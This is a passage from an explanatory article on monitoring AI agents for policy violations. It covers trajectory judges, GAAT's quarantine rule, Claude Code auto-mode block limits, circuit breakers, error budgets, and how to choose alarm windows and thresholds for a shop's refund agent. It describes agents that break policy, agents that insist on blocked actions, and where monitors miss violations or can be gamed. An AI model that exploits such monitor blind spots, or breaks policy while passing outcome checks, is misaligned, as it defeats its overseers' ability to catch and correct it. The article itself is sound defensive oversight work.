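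One of their examples shows that a violation can span several agents as well as several steps. A bank must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent that has read about a pending deal delegates a task to a trading agent, and the reply may contain related information. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, and only a judge that can see both agents' paths can detect the violation.

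Palumbo and colleagues show how often grading only the outcome can miss violations in the steps that led to it. They examined 1,368 runs of simulated retail customer service from the τ²-bench benchmark, in which the agents had the written policy but no software enforced it. In 17 runs, the agent looked up products before confirming who the customer was, which the policy forbids. The benchmark gave 13 of those runs full marks. In three other runs, the agent modified an order's items and then changed its address in a later turn, although the policy locks an order once its items are modified. All three received full marks because the final database was correct.

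When FORGE enforced the retail rules in another 1,368 runs, it denied 153 calls in 131 runs, or nearly one run in ten. Of those denials, 24 concerned where a refund would go and 27 concerned a missing confirmation from the customer. Palumbo and colleagues treat the denials as attempted violations, so a badly translated rule would inflate the count, while a loose rule would lower it. Their airline policy, for example, accepts a customer's confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even if she was agreeing to a change in a different reservation.

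Judging paths takes more reading than judging single actions. A model that rereads the session so far at each of 20 steps reads 210 events in total instead of 20. Waiting until the session ends requires only one reading, but by then the agent may have paid several refunds. Judging paths also makes the flag rate depend on whether the shop counts sessions or actions. One bad session of five actions is either one flag in one session or one flag in five actions, so the shop must use the same denominator for its threshold as for its count.

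### What a count of alerts leaves out

OpenAI has used a monitor of this kind on its internal coding agents. In March 2026, it reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level.

The report shows that an operator can judge whole trajectories at this scale without producing more serious alerts than its reviewers can handle, but it does not show how many violations the monitor missed. The miss rate is the number of unflagged violations divided by the number of all violations, and a count of alerts gives neither number. If every alert was correct, the same count would fit a monitor that overlooked 100 violations and missed 9%, or one that overlooked 100,000 and missed 99%. The absence of top-level alerts could likewise mean that no agent did anything so serious or that the monitor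 failed to recognise it.

Reading a random sample of unflagged trajectories would help, but finding rare violations requires a very large sample. Suppose there were 20 million trajectories and reviewers found no violations in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged ones. They could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged trajectories was a violation, but there could still be almost 20,000 violations. An operator can also plant known violations and count how many the monitor flags. This measures recall directly, but only for the kinds of violation the operator thought to plant.

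### When people disagree about the policy

Anyone who measures accuracy assumes that the right answer is known, but a policy's wording may not determine it. The shop's policy covers "damaged goods", and a customer wants to return a kettle that works but arrived in a crushed box. One employee would approve the refund because the kettle was a present, while another would refuse because the kettle is fine. Neither has misread the policy, because it doesn't specify whether damaged packaging counts.

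Palumbo and colleagues face this problem when they translate policies into Datalog. They check that every requirement in the text has a formal rule and that every rule has support in the text. A failed check may mean the translation is wrong or the original is ambiguous. Either way, someone must revise the formal policy before the software enforces it. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding ambiguous runs, which makes their labels more reliable but their test easier than the shop's work.

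Disagreement between labellers limits how well a judge's accuracy can be measured. If two employees label the same 1,000 refunds and differ on 60, a judge that reproduces the first employee's verdicts will score 94% against the second's. A higher score against the second employee would show only that the judge had learned how that employee reads the policy.

Labelling errors distort measured recall much more when violations are rare. If 10,000 refunds from the healthy agent include 50 violations, and the labellers recognise all 50 but also mislabel 1% of the compliant refunds, their list will contain about 150 supposed violations. A perfect judge would flag only the 50 real ones, so it would appear to miss two-thirds of the violations. The shop might then replace it with a judge that makes the same mistakes as the labellers.

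The shop can reduce the disagreement by having two employees label the same sample independently, then rewriting the clauses they disagree on. For example, it could state whether a crushed box counts as damage. Where the wording must stay open, the shop can let the judge return "unclear" and count those refunds separately, as it does when evidence is missing from the log.

A rate monitor can work with a somewhat vague policy if the judge applies one reading consistently, because the shop is looking for a change in the flag rate. A judge that always treats crushed boxes as outside the policy adds a similar number of flags each week, as long as a similar number of crushed boxes arrive. If careless deliveries crushed more boxes one week, the flag rate would rise even though the agent was deciding as before.

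## Which rules turn flagged actions into a suspension?

The shop needs a rule for how many flags it takes to suspend the refund agent. Existing systems count flags over a session, count them in a rolling window, calculate their share of all actions, or compare that share with an allowance. The numbers published with these rules mostly do not suit the refund agent. Some would suspend it while it was healthy, and others would let it run for hours, or indefinitely, after the faulty update.

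Under the shop's assumed figures, the judge flags 1.4% of the agent's actions while it is healthy and 8.9% after the faulty update.

### Three in a row, or twenty in total

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews shell commands and other risky actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Claude Code then asks the user for permission, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. Users cannot change either threshold.

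In September 2026 Anthropic changed the review but kept these numbers. It moved the classifier to its own servers by default for more customers (Anthropic, 2026). On those servers, the classifier now also checks read-only and sandboxed commands. Reviewing more actions creates more chances for a mistaken block, so a session may now reach 20 blocks sooner.

The limit of three consecutive blocks detects an agent that keeps attempting something forbidden. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature, describes the fallback as a response to Claude insisting on blocked actions. An agent that takes a permitted action between blocked attempts never reaches three in a row, but its total number of blocks for the session still rises. That total resets to zero only after it reaches its own limit and causes a pause.

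Neither limit would work well for the refund agent. If each action has an independent probability *p* of a flag, the average number of actions before three flags in a row is:

(1 − p³) ÷ (p³ × (1 − p))

For the faulty agent, with *p* at 0.089, this comes to about 1,560 actions, or nearly eight hours, during which the shop pays about 156 wrongful refunds. The faulty agent reaches a total of 20 flags much sooner, after about 225 actions, or just over an hour. But the healthy agent also reaches 20, after about seven hours, because old flags stay in the count.

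Counting by session can also miss violations when sessions are short. A coding session can last for hours, but the refund agent might open a new session for each customer and take only five actions in it. It would then never reach 20, however many customers it wrongly refunded, so the shop would have to count across sessions.

The calculation also assumes that flags are independent, but in Claude Code a run of blocks often has a single cause. Anthropic's configuration guide says that repeated denials for one destination usually mean the classifier lacks context. By default, the classifier treats a company's own cloud storage as external, so an agent told to save files there may be blocked three times in a row despite doing nothing wrong. Three flags with the same cause are little better evidence than one. The user can fix this without changing the agent by listing the storage as trusted.

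When a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request, Claude Code does not count the resulting denial towards either limit. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict for ten responses in a row, Claude Code can end the agent's turn. A lack of verdicts is thus a separate fault, much like a rise in undecidable events at the shop.

When an automated run with nobody to answer a prompt reaches a threshold, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent continues without being suspended. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a developer's personal site, describes an earlier rule that ended such runs at the threshold.

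When a person is present, the pause leaves decisions to that person, who may judge worse than the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had answered 50 or more prompts refused it only about 5% of the time. The testers in the experiment were not working on their own code, and no pause had warned them, so a user who has just seen three blocks may be more careful. Still, a shop that sends a suspended agent's customers to staff should check that the staff judge refund requests better than the software.

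Anthropic also reports that at one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. That figure does not show how many sessions reached either threshold.

### Counting violations in a rolling window

Pathak and Jain call their system Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry, or GAAT. It counts violations over a rolling window, so old ones eventually drop out. GAAT has five response levels: allow (0), alert (1), flag (2), redirect (3) and quarantine (4). It sets the level by this rule:

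level = min(4, base + ⌊H/k⌋)

*base* is the starting level for the type of violation, *H* is the number of violations in window *W*, and *k* is the number of violations needed to raise the level by one. The half-brackets mean rounding down. With *k* = 2 and a base of 0, two violations lead to an alert, four to a flag, six to redirection and eight to quarantine.

GAAT also has a circuit breaker that quarantines an agent immediately if it commits more than 3*k* violations within a quarter of the window (*W*/4). With *k* = 2, the seventh violation within *W*/4 triggers the quarantine.

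| Base level | Violations in W that lead to quarantine | Violations in W/4 that trip the breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |

The graduated rule quarantines the agent after (4 − base) × *k* violations, and the breaker does so after 3*k* + 1. Pathak and Jain present the breaker as a safeguard against rapid bursts, such as a compromised agent that keeps retrying. As printed, however, it can act before the graduated rule only for violations that start at the "allow" level (base 0), and with *k* = 2 it acts only one violation sooner.

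The breaker also stays tripped until an operator resets it, whereas the level set by the formula can fall without anyone looking into the cause. For example, an agent with a base of 0 and six violations in the window is at level 3. When two of those violations pass out of the window, it drops to level 2.

*H* can fall as well as rise, so an agent with an uneven record could move between levels 2 and 3 indefinitely. Pathak and Jain overlook this in their proof that the level always settles, where they argue that the level rises with *H* and cannot exceed 4. In their simulations, the level settled in 97.37% of 10,000 runs, and in 99.91% once they added the breaker. They attribute the failures without the breaker to violation rates above 0.4 per processing cycle, which they say break one of the proof's assumptions, but that assumption as stated allows one violation per cycle.

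Suppose the shop adopts the rule with a one-hour window, *k* = 2 and a base of 0, and counts flags as violations. The faulty agent reaches eight flags after about 27 minutes on average. It collects only four or five in a typical 15 minutes, so the breaker rarely matters. The healthy agent has about three flags in the window and spends much of its time at level 1. Staff may soon ignore an alert that is nearly always on.

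### What GAAT's tests measured

In the headline result, GAAT prevented 98.3% of violations across ten runs of 500 operations, compared with 27.1% for a dashboard. Each run contained 25 planted violations, so GAAT missed about four of the 250. Three other systems prevented between 76.8% and 89.4% and wrongly acted on 1.8% to 4.2% of legitimate operations, compared with 0.9% for GAAT. The dashboard had no false positives because it enforced nothing, but that makes it hard to see how it prevented 27.1% of the violations.

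These figures describe single operations. To judge a suspension rule, the shop also needs to know how soon GAAT quarantines a misbehaving agent and how often it quarantines a good one, which the figures don't measure. The closest evidence is a test in which Pathak and Jain varied the violation rate. The average response level rose from 1.0 when 0.1% of operations broke policy to 2.3 at 5% and 3.2 at 10%. The prevention rates from the same test are harder to trust because ten runs of 1,000 operations at a 0.1% violation rate contain only about ten violations in total, too few to produce the reported 99.92%.

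Pathak and Jain also report that GAAT prevented 99.7% of violations and missed about 37 in 12,000 traces collected over 48 hours, with no planted violations. They consider this figure more representative of real use. But 37 is 0.3% of the traces, so the 99.7% seems to be the share of traces without a missed violation. If one trace in 20 contained a violation, as in the planted test, there would be 600 violations, and missing 37 would mean a prevention rate of about 94%.

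When Pathak and Jain replaced the graduated responses with a choice between allowing and denying, false positives rose from 1.1% to 8.9%. They explain that the simpler system had to deny borderline cases, those with confidence scores between 0.48 and 0.52, while the full system could respond more mildly. For the shop, a milder response would be sending a doubtful refund to an employee instead of refusing it.

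The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper gives GAAT's ordinary false-positive rate as 0.9%, 1.1% and 0.14% in different places. Part of the improvement may also come from defining a false positive as a legitimate operation "incorrectly enforced". If a mistaken alert does not count as enforcement, a system that issues alerts will score better even if its judge is no more accurate.

The planted violations were of four known types: missing consent, biased outcomes, data leaving its permitted region, and unauthorised access. Pathak and Jain chose both the rules and the violations, so the test shows only that GAAT can stop problems its designers anticipated. They acknowledge that its performance against an agent that adapts to the monitor is unknown.

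The GAAT researchers also set up the rival systems themselves, mostly with default settings and without asking the makers for advice. A specialist might have got better results from NeMo Guardrails, the NVIDIA product in the comparison, by writing checks that follow data from one agent to the next. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that GAAT did better than these products as the researchers configured them.

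### A bound that leaves out the counting

Pathak and Jain also offer a limit on the probability of false quarantine, written P(FQ):

P(FQ) ≤ ε + (1 − ε)δ

In this formula, ε is the rate of noise in the telemetry and δ is the judge's false-positive rate. With ε at 2% and δ at 1.1%, the limit is 3.08%. It held in 84.38% of 10,000 simulations. Pathak and Jain attribute the failures to correlated noise, meaning that errors tended to occur together. To correct for this, they multiply the limit by (1 + ρ), where ρ measures the correlation. A correlation of 0.2 raises the limit to about 3.7%. The corrected limit is still an estimate, and it held in 96.1% of simulations with correlations up to 0.4.

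The formula gives the chance of a wrong verdict on one event and doesn't include *H*, *k* or *W*, but a quarantine usually depends on how many wrong verdicts accumulate. At 200 actions an hour, an error rate of 3.08% produces about six wrong flags an hour. With a one-hour window, *k* = 2 and a base of 1, six flags are enough for quarantine. A healthy agent could therefore be quarantined every few hours even though the error rate on single events stayed within the limit.

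### Missing events

A count of flags misses any violation that never reached the log, so GAAT looks for gaps in the log with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of the order in which an agent's events normally occur. Pathak and Jain trained it on 8,000 normal traces. GAAT raises an alert when a sequence is less likely under the model than 95% of the training sequences.

The model detected 92.3% of omissions. A simpler check on the number of events detected only 71%, because many agents' activity normally varies from one moment to the next. The model's misses came mainly from retries and fallbacks that it had not seen in training. Its alert level implies that about one normal sequence in 20 will look suspicious. In the omission test, availability fell by 11.5% because the system refused high-risk operations whose telemetry it could not verify.

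### Failure-rate circuit breakers

The circuit breakers that Fowler and Microsoft describe for ordinary software count failures. Many breakers instead calculate the share of recent calls that failed, which prevents heavy traffic alone from tripping them. Such a breaker normally has three states:

1. **Closed.** Calls go through, and the software records whether each one fails.
2. **Open.** The failure rate has reached the threshold, so the software refuses all calls for a fixed time.
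3. **Half-open.** The software lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, the breaker closes again. If too many fail, it reopens.

Resilience4j, a widely used Java library, checks the last 100 calls by default and blocks further calls when at least 50% of them have failed. After 60 seconds, it allows ten trial calls. It calculates a failure rate only once it has recorded at least 100 calls. Without a minimum, one failure on the first call would be a 100% failure rate.

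If the shop treated each flag as a failed call, these defaults would almost never stop the faulty agent, which produces about nine flags in 100 actions. It would reach 50 flags only if it broke policy in about 62% of its actions. The threshold makes sense for a web service that has stopped responding, since most calls to it fail. But an agent that has misread one clause of a returns policy still handles most refunds correctly.

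The trial calls do not suit the refund agent well either. A crashed service often recovers when someone restarts it or when traffic drops, and a few calls are enough to check whether it is back. The refund agent's faulty update would still be faulty after 60 seconds. Ten trial refunds would produce no flags about 39% of the time, and with the 50% threshold, the agent would return to work more than 99% of the time. The shop would also have to pay for any wrongful refunds among the ten.

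### Error budgets and burn rates

An error budget is the share of bad results that an operator accepts over a set period. If a web service promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days, its budget is the remaining 0.1%. The burn rate shows how quickly the service is using that budget:

burn rate = observed bad rate ÷ allowed bad rate

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At a burn rate of 10, it lasts three.

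Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, a guide to running large online services, recommends alerts that check a long and a short window together. The long window shows that the service has used a meaningful part of its budget. The short window confirms that the problem is continuing, so the alert ends soon after a repair. The fastest alert fires when a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in one hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so this is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4.

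The last column below applies Google's values to the refund agent, assuming the shop allows the judge to flag 2% of actions. The shop has to allow more than 1.4%, because the judge flags that share even when the agent is healthy.

| Google's response | Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Flag rate needed at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page an engineer at once | 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 28.8% |
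| Page an engineer at once | 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 12% |
| Open a ticket for later | 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 2% |

The faulty agent's burn rate is 8.9 ÷ 2, or about 4.5, which is too low to trigger either urgent alert. To reach a burn rate of 14.4, the agent would have to break policy in more than a third of its actions. The slow alert fires when the three-day average passes 2%, nearly six hours after the faulty update. By then the agent has made about 116 wrongful refunds, and the alert only creates a ticket for someone to read later.

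Google's values suit services that rarely fail. A service with an allowance of 0.1% reaches a burn rate of 14.4 when 1.44% of requests fail, but with an allowance of 2%, it takes 28.8% of actions being bad. The short window is also meant for heavy traffic. A busy web service handles thousands of requests in five minutes, while the refund agent takes about 17 actions. The shop can still use burn rates, but it has to calculate its own thresholds from its allowance and traffic.

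### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes how the toolkit applies error budgets and circuit breakers to agents, borrowing both from site reliability engineering, the discipline behind Google's guide. According to mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on Microsoft's Linux and open-source blog, the software automatically restricts an agent's capabilities when more than 1% of its actions violate policy, and lifts the restriction when the agent recovers.

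The healthy refund agent would fail this test in an ordinary hour. It breaks policy in only 0.5% of its actions, but the judge flags 1.4%, and the software uses the flagged rate. A 1% limit is reasonable if the judge makes almost no mistakes, as when it checks hard limits. With the shop's judge, false positives alone are enough to reach 1%.

The toolkit's reliability package, Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, counts every policy violation against an error budget. Its example settings raise an alert at a burn rate of 2 and page an engineer at 10. They also restore the old version if the burn rate exceeds 5 during the gradual release of a new one. With the shop's 2% allowance, the faulty agent's burn rate of 4.5 would raise the alert but would not page an engineer or restore the old version.

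Microsoft's example for gradual releases also restores the old version after any policy violation. Suppose the shop followed the example's schedule and sent 5% of its refunds to a healthy new version for two hours, then 25% for four hours. The new version would take about 220 actions. At a flag rate of 1.4%, the probability of at least one flag is about 95%, so the shop would reject nearly every good update. The rule would work if it covered only breaches of the $200 limit, which software can check exactly.

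The toolkit can also restrict an agent through a trust score from 0 to 1,000. By default, an agent needs at least 400 to use its tools normally, and below that it can only read data in an isolated environment. The operator can have the software lower the agent's trust level when, for example, the policy engine classifies an action as destructive. The score also falls over time if nothing supports it. A refund agent that sat idle over a long holiday might therefore lose permissions even though the judge had flagged none of its actions.

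## How should the window and the threshold be chosen?

Since the published settings mostly do not suit the refund agent, the shop has to calculate its own. It starts from two flag rates, one for the healthy agent and one for the faulty agent. If *v* is the violation rate, the judge flags 80% of violations and 1% of compliant actions, so:

flag rate = 0.8*v* + 0.01(1 − *v*)

For the healthy agent, *v* is 0.005, so the flag rate is 0.4% + 0.995%, or about 1.4%. After the faulty update, *v* is 0.1, so the flag rate is 8% + 0.9%, or 8.9%. The violation rate has risen twentyfold but the flag rate only about sixfold, because most of the healthy agent's flags are mistaken.

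A threshold of 5% is roughly midway between the two. The table shows how it performs with three window lengths at 200 actions an hour.

| Window | Flags needed | Chance that a full healthy window trips | Expected delay after the faulty update | Violations in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 actions | 3 | 3.4% | 31 actions (9 minutes) | 3 |
| 200 actions | 10 | 0.06% | 96 actions (29 minutes) | 10 |
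| 1,000 actions | 50 | Below one in a trillion | 480 actions (2.4 hours) | 48 |

The chances in the third column assume that flags are independent. The number of flags in a window then follows a binomial distribution, and because flags are rare, a Poisson distribution with the same mean is close to it. For 50 healthy actions the mean μ is 50 × 0.01395, or about 0.7, and the chance of three or more flags is:

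1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2) ≈ 3.4%

The exact binomial figure is 3.3%.

The delay is the number of actions it takes after the update for the average flag count to reach the threshold. When the update goes live, the 200-action window still holds healthy actions, which contribute 2.79 flags on average. Each faulty action that replaces a healthy one adds an average of 0.089 − 0.01395 = 0.07505 flags, so the average count reaches ten after (10 − 2.79) ÷ 0.07505, or about 96 actions. Individual delays will vary around this average.

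### Overlapping windows

The 3.4% applies to a single check of one full window. The monitor checks after every action, so it looks at a new window each time, and each one shares 49 of its 50 actions with the last. Fang and Siegmund (2014), in *Poisson Approximation for Two Scan Statistics with Rates of Convergence*, give an approximation for this situation. For yes-or-no events such as flags, with a window of *n* actions, a threshold of *k* flags and a flag rate *f*, it comes to:

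false alarms per action ≈ P(exactly *k* flags in *n* actions) × (*k*/*n* − *f*)

Alarms come in clumps because when one window exceeds the threshold, its neighbours usually do too. The second factor corrects for this by counting each clump once. In one check, the approximation gave 2.96%, and the accurate value was 2.94%.

By this formula, the rule of 3 flags in 50 actions suspends the healthy agent about once every 790 actions, or every four hours. The rule of 10 in 200 does so about once every 64,000 actions, or every 13 days. If the shop checked only non-overlapping windows, the intervals would be about 1,500 and 350,000 actions. Terranova's *Peak finding through Scan Statistics* describes a simpler Poisson formula for physics data, which gives similar results for continuous checking, 770 and 57,000 actions. Some statistical tests are designed to remain valid under continuous checking,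 but a plain rolling window needs this correction.

### A window of actions or a window of time

Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker* documentation describes two kinds of window. One holds the last *N* calls, and the other holds all calls from the last *N* seconds. They behave alike while traffic is steady but differ when it varies, as a shop's does between quiet nights and busy sales.

Suppose traffic rises to 1,000 actions an hour during a sale. A one-hour window then holds 1,000 actions, and the faulty agent commits about 48 violations in the 29 minutes before the alarm. With a window of 200 actions, the alarm comes after about six minutes and ten violations. At night, with 20 actions an hour, a 200-action window covers ten hours. The alarm takes nearly five hours, but the number of violations is still about ten.

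A window fixed by count therefore keeps the harm from a fault roughly constant when traffic changes. That suits refunds, because the shop loses money with each wrongful action and an hour without customers does no harm. But the window may hold old evidence. On a quiet Monday morning, some of the flags could date from Saturday, before someone changed the agent's instructions. The shop should therefore empty the window whenever it changes the agent or the judge.

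### When there are too few actions

At night, a one-hour window holds only 20 actions, so a single flag is 5% of them. The healthy agent would get at least one flag, and so reach the threshold, in about 24% of these hours.

The usual remedy is to require a minimum number of events, such as Resilience4j's default of 100 calls, but this delays the alarm for an agent that gets everything wrong from the start. The shop can avoid this delay by stating the rule as a count, "ten flags among the last 200 actions", and applying it from the first action. One flag in 20 actions is then only one of the ten needed, while an agent with ten flags in its first ten actions is suspended after the tenth. Starting from an empty window, the faulty agent takes about 112 actions to collect ten flags instead of 96.

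Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on turning service-level objectives into alerts, gives a more extreme case of a service that receives ten requests an hour and has a 99.9% success target. One failed request uses 13.9% of its 30-day error budget. Google suggests pooling small services that could fail for the same reason, or generating artificial traffic. The shop could send its agent test requests at night, including some that the returns policy clearly does not cover. But Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide a fault that affects only real users, so the shop should count its test requests separately. It can also use them to check the judge, because it knows the right answers.

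### Which actions belong in the denominator

So far, the returns policy could apply to every action counted. Suppose the agent also makes nine harmless look-ups for every such action, and the judge never flags them. If the shop counts the look-ups too, the faulty agent's flag rate drops from 8.9% to 0.89%, and a 5% threshold will almost certainly never trip.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5% would work only while the mix of actions stayed the same. If an update doubled the agent's look-ups, the faulty rate would fall to about 0.47% even if the number of wrongful refunds stayed the same. The denominator should therefore include only actions that could have broken the policy. Resilience4j lets operators mark certain errors as ignored, so they count as neither failures nor successes. The shop can treat look-ups and undecidable events the same way.

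Counting by action can also mislead when flags cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector for tool calls that leak information. A threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls caught most leaking calls, but the 5% rate did not indicate how many episodes the detector would halt, because flags clustered within episodes. A stricter threshold, set by episode for halting an agent, caught only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak. If one confusing conversation at the shop can produce five flags, two such conversations would suspend the agent under the rule of 10 in 200. Measuring the window in sessions and counting each session at most once would prevent this.

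### Separate rates

A single rate for the whole agent can hide a fault that affects only some customers. Suppose 10% of refund actions are for gift orders, and an update causes the agent to break policy in 30% of those actions. The flag rate on gift orders rises to 24.7%, but the overall rate rises only to 3.7%. The rule of 10 in 200 would trip only when flags happened to cluster. A separate window for gift orders would show the fault clearly.

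Separate windows do not necessarily cause more false suspensions. If each action belongs to exactly one group and every group uses the rule of 10 in 200, the total number of false suspensions per action stays the same, provided the groups have similar healthy flag rates. Separate windows do take longer to fill, and gift orders would need ten hours to supply 200 actions. Tracking a separate rate for each policy can cause more false suspensions, because the judge may check the same refund against several policies. Ten policies with similar flag rates would produce roughly ten times as many.

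Each group also needs enough cases to set and test its own threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors that read a model's internal activity, distinguishes a limit on false alarms overall from a stricter limit that holds in every group. The paper does not claim to meet the stricter limit, because several groups of tasks in its benchmark had too few cases. Google recommends sorting requests into a few classes by importance instead of choosing separate settings for a hundred kinds of request.

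Thresholds may also need to differ because some mistakes do more harm than others. Pathak and Jain first used one confidence threshold for both personal data and routine analytics, and more than 6% of legitimate operations triggered enforcement. Using a separate threshold for each level of risk reduced this to 0.9%. Their thresholds apply to single events, but the same reasoning holds for counts. *RATION* keeps each running quantity separate for this purpose, with its own limit. Separate rates also let the shop respond more narrowly. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists suspending a specific feature among the possible responses to an alarm, so a fault in gift refunds need not stop other refunds.

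### Weights for severity

If the shop gives larger wrongful refunds more weight because they cost it more, a few heavy flags can dominate the count. Suppose one refund in ten is for $100 or more, and a flag on such a refund counts as five points instead of one. If the shop keeps its threshold at ten points, two of these flags are enough to reach it. The chance that a full window from a healthy system reaches the threshold rises from 0.06% to about 5.6%.

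To bring it back to around 0.05%, the shop would have to raise the threshold to 20 points. The alarm would then take about 153 actions instead of 96 to detect an ordinary fault spread evenly over large and small refunds. Weights therefore make sense if the shop is especially worried about faults in large refunds and will accept slower detection of other faults. A separate count for large refunds is easier to understand and leaves the main rule unchanged.

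How severe a violation is also differs from how likely it is to have happened. If the judge gives reliable probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags, the shop can multiply each probability by the amount of the refund and add the results to get the expected loss. Checking the probabilities requires labelled records of agents' actions, which Kaptein and colleagues say are not yet available at the scale needed.

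### Setting the threshold from costs

Nothing so far shows that 5% is the right threshold. Factories have faced the same choice for decades when monitoring production. In the cost-based approach, which *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) traces to work by Duncan in 1956, the operator chooses the settings that minimise the long-run average cost. This is the expected cost of one cycle divided by its expected length. A cycle starts with the process working properly and ends when a fault has been repaired. Its cost includes false alarms, poor production before the alarm, the search for the cause, the repair and the monitoring.

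Most of these costs are about the same for the shop whichever threshold it chooses, so it can compare rules by two of them:

cost per month = (false suspensions × cost of each) + (faults × violations before the alarm × cost of each)

Suppose a false suspension lasts an hour while someone reads the flags, and staff handle the 200 waiting actions at an extra cost of $3 each, or $600 in total. Suppose also that each violation costs $60 and the agent develops one fault in 30 days of operation.

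| Rule | False suspensions in 30 days | Cost of false suspensions | Cost of violations before the alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 flags in 50 | 182 | $109,000 | $180 | About $110,000 |
| 10 flags in 200 | 2.3 | $1,350 | $580 | $1,930 |
| 12 flags in 200 | 0.16 | $90 | $740 | $830 |
| 50 flags in 1,000 | Almost none | $0 | $2,880 | $2,880 |

Raising the threshold from 10 flags to 12 in the 200-action window allows about three more wrongful refunds per fault, at a total cost of $160, but saves roughly $1,260 a month by avoiding false suspensions. The lower threshold would be cheaper only if the agent developed about eight faults a month, or if each violation cost around $470, which is more than the $200 refund limit. By the same calculation, a faster alarm would be better for an agent whose violations do greater harm.

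The estimates are approximate, partly because overlapping windows reuse old events. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi show that a standard cost formula is wrong for monitors of this kind, by up to 20% in their examples. They recommend estimating costs by simulation instead, and found that 10,000 simulated cycles were accurate enough. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) applies cost-based design to a cumulative-sum detector, which adds up evidence without a fixed window.

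If the shop cannot quantify these harms, it can set a limit on false alarms and choose the threshold that catches the most violations within that limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses this approach. With a limit of one false suspension in 30 days, the threshold is 11 flags (5.5%) for the 200-action window and six flags (12%) for the 50-action window. The 12% threshold is higher than the faulty agent's average flag rate. The 50-action window looked fast in the first table only because it raised many false alarms.

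A false-alarm budget does not guarantee a useful monitor. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns when an agent's task is likely to fail, set its thresholds to allow false alarms on 10% of successful tasks. In 25 of 48 test runs, the monitor never raised an alert, because it sorted tasks into only a few levels of risk and so many successful tasks reached the top level that alerting at that level would have exceeded the budget. The best results came from a customer-service benchmark, where one setting caught 83.7% of failures with 8.8% false alarms. Another setting produced 11.2% false alarms, slightly over the target. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found a single calibrated threshold simple and effective, but the performance of such a monitor depends on the quality of its signal, which for the refund agent comes from the judge.

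### A short and a long window together

The rule of 12 flags in 200 actions suits a fault that raises the violation rate to 10%, but it could take much longer to detect a milder one. If the agent broke policy in 3% of its actions, the flag rate would be 3.4%, and the alarm would take roughly 1,800 actions, or nine hours. A second rule, 28 flags in 1,000 actions, would detect this fault in about 700 actions but add one false suspension about every seven weeks. Suspending the agent when either rule trips would catch serious faults quickly and mild ones reasonably well.

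The alerts that Google recommends instead fire only when a long window and a short one, a twelfth as long, both exceed the threshold at once. Adding a short window to the shop's original rule of 10 flags in 200 actions wouldn't change when the agent is suspended. The short window would cover about 17 actions. The count can rise to ten only when the newest action is flagged, and one flag in 17 actions is 5.9%, already above the rule's 5% threshold. The shop also doesn't need a short window to end the alert, because a suspended agent produces no new actions.

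Some monitoring tools can also wait to raise an alarm until the rate has stayed high for a set time. Google advises against this because the timer restarts whenever the rate drops below the threshold, even briefly. In its example, a service fails completely for five minutes in every ten, and a rule that requires ten bad minutes in a row never raises an alert.

### A trial without enforcement

All these calculations depend on the healthy flag rate, which the shop has to measure. It can do so by running the judge and the counter for a while without letting them suspend the agent. Resilience4j has a mode for this that records every result and lets all calls through. The shop would keep its $200 limit in force during the trial.

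A short trial can give a misleading estimate of the flag rate. In 1,000 actions, or five hours, the healthy agent produces about 14 flags, which is compatible with a true flag rate anywhere from 0.8% to 2.3%. If the true rate were 2.3%, the rule of 12 in 200 would suspend the healthy agent about every three days instead of every six months. A full week includes a weekend and gives around 470 flags, which narrows the range to about 1.3% to 1.5%.

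The trial's 1,000 actions would include far fewer violations than flags. There would be only about five violations, too few to show whether the judge catches 80% of them or 50%. For a policy that the agent breaks less often, the trial might include no violations, and the shop could then say with 95% confidence only that the violation rate was below about 0.3%.

The shop also can't reliably infer the violation rate from the flag rate. A flag rate of 1.4% implies a violation rate of 0.5% if the judge flags 1% of compliant actions, but only about 0.25% if it flags 1.2% of them. Staff therefore need to read the flagged actions and a sample of the others. Their review also guards against accepting the flag rate of an already faulty agent as normal.

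The shop should choose its threshold on one part of the trial and test it on another. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* reports that a threshold set on the episodes used to train its detector did not carry over to new ones. Terranova notes a related problem in physics, where choosing a window after looking at the data makes the calculated chance of a false alarm unreliable.

Enforcement can also change the data the monitor uses. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that help maintain machines. It was meant to reject at most 5% of the data windows from healthy machines, but it rejected more when its designers calibrated it one window at a time. Each rejected window was left out of the history used for later checks, so one rejection could lead to several more. The monitor met the target when they calibrated it on whole sequences that included this effect. If the shop plans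 to leave blocked refunds out of its count, it should also leave them out when it replays the trial data.

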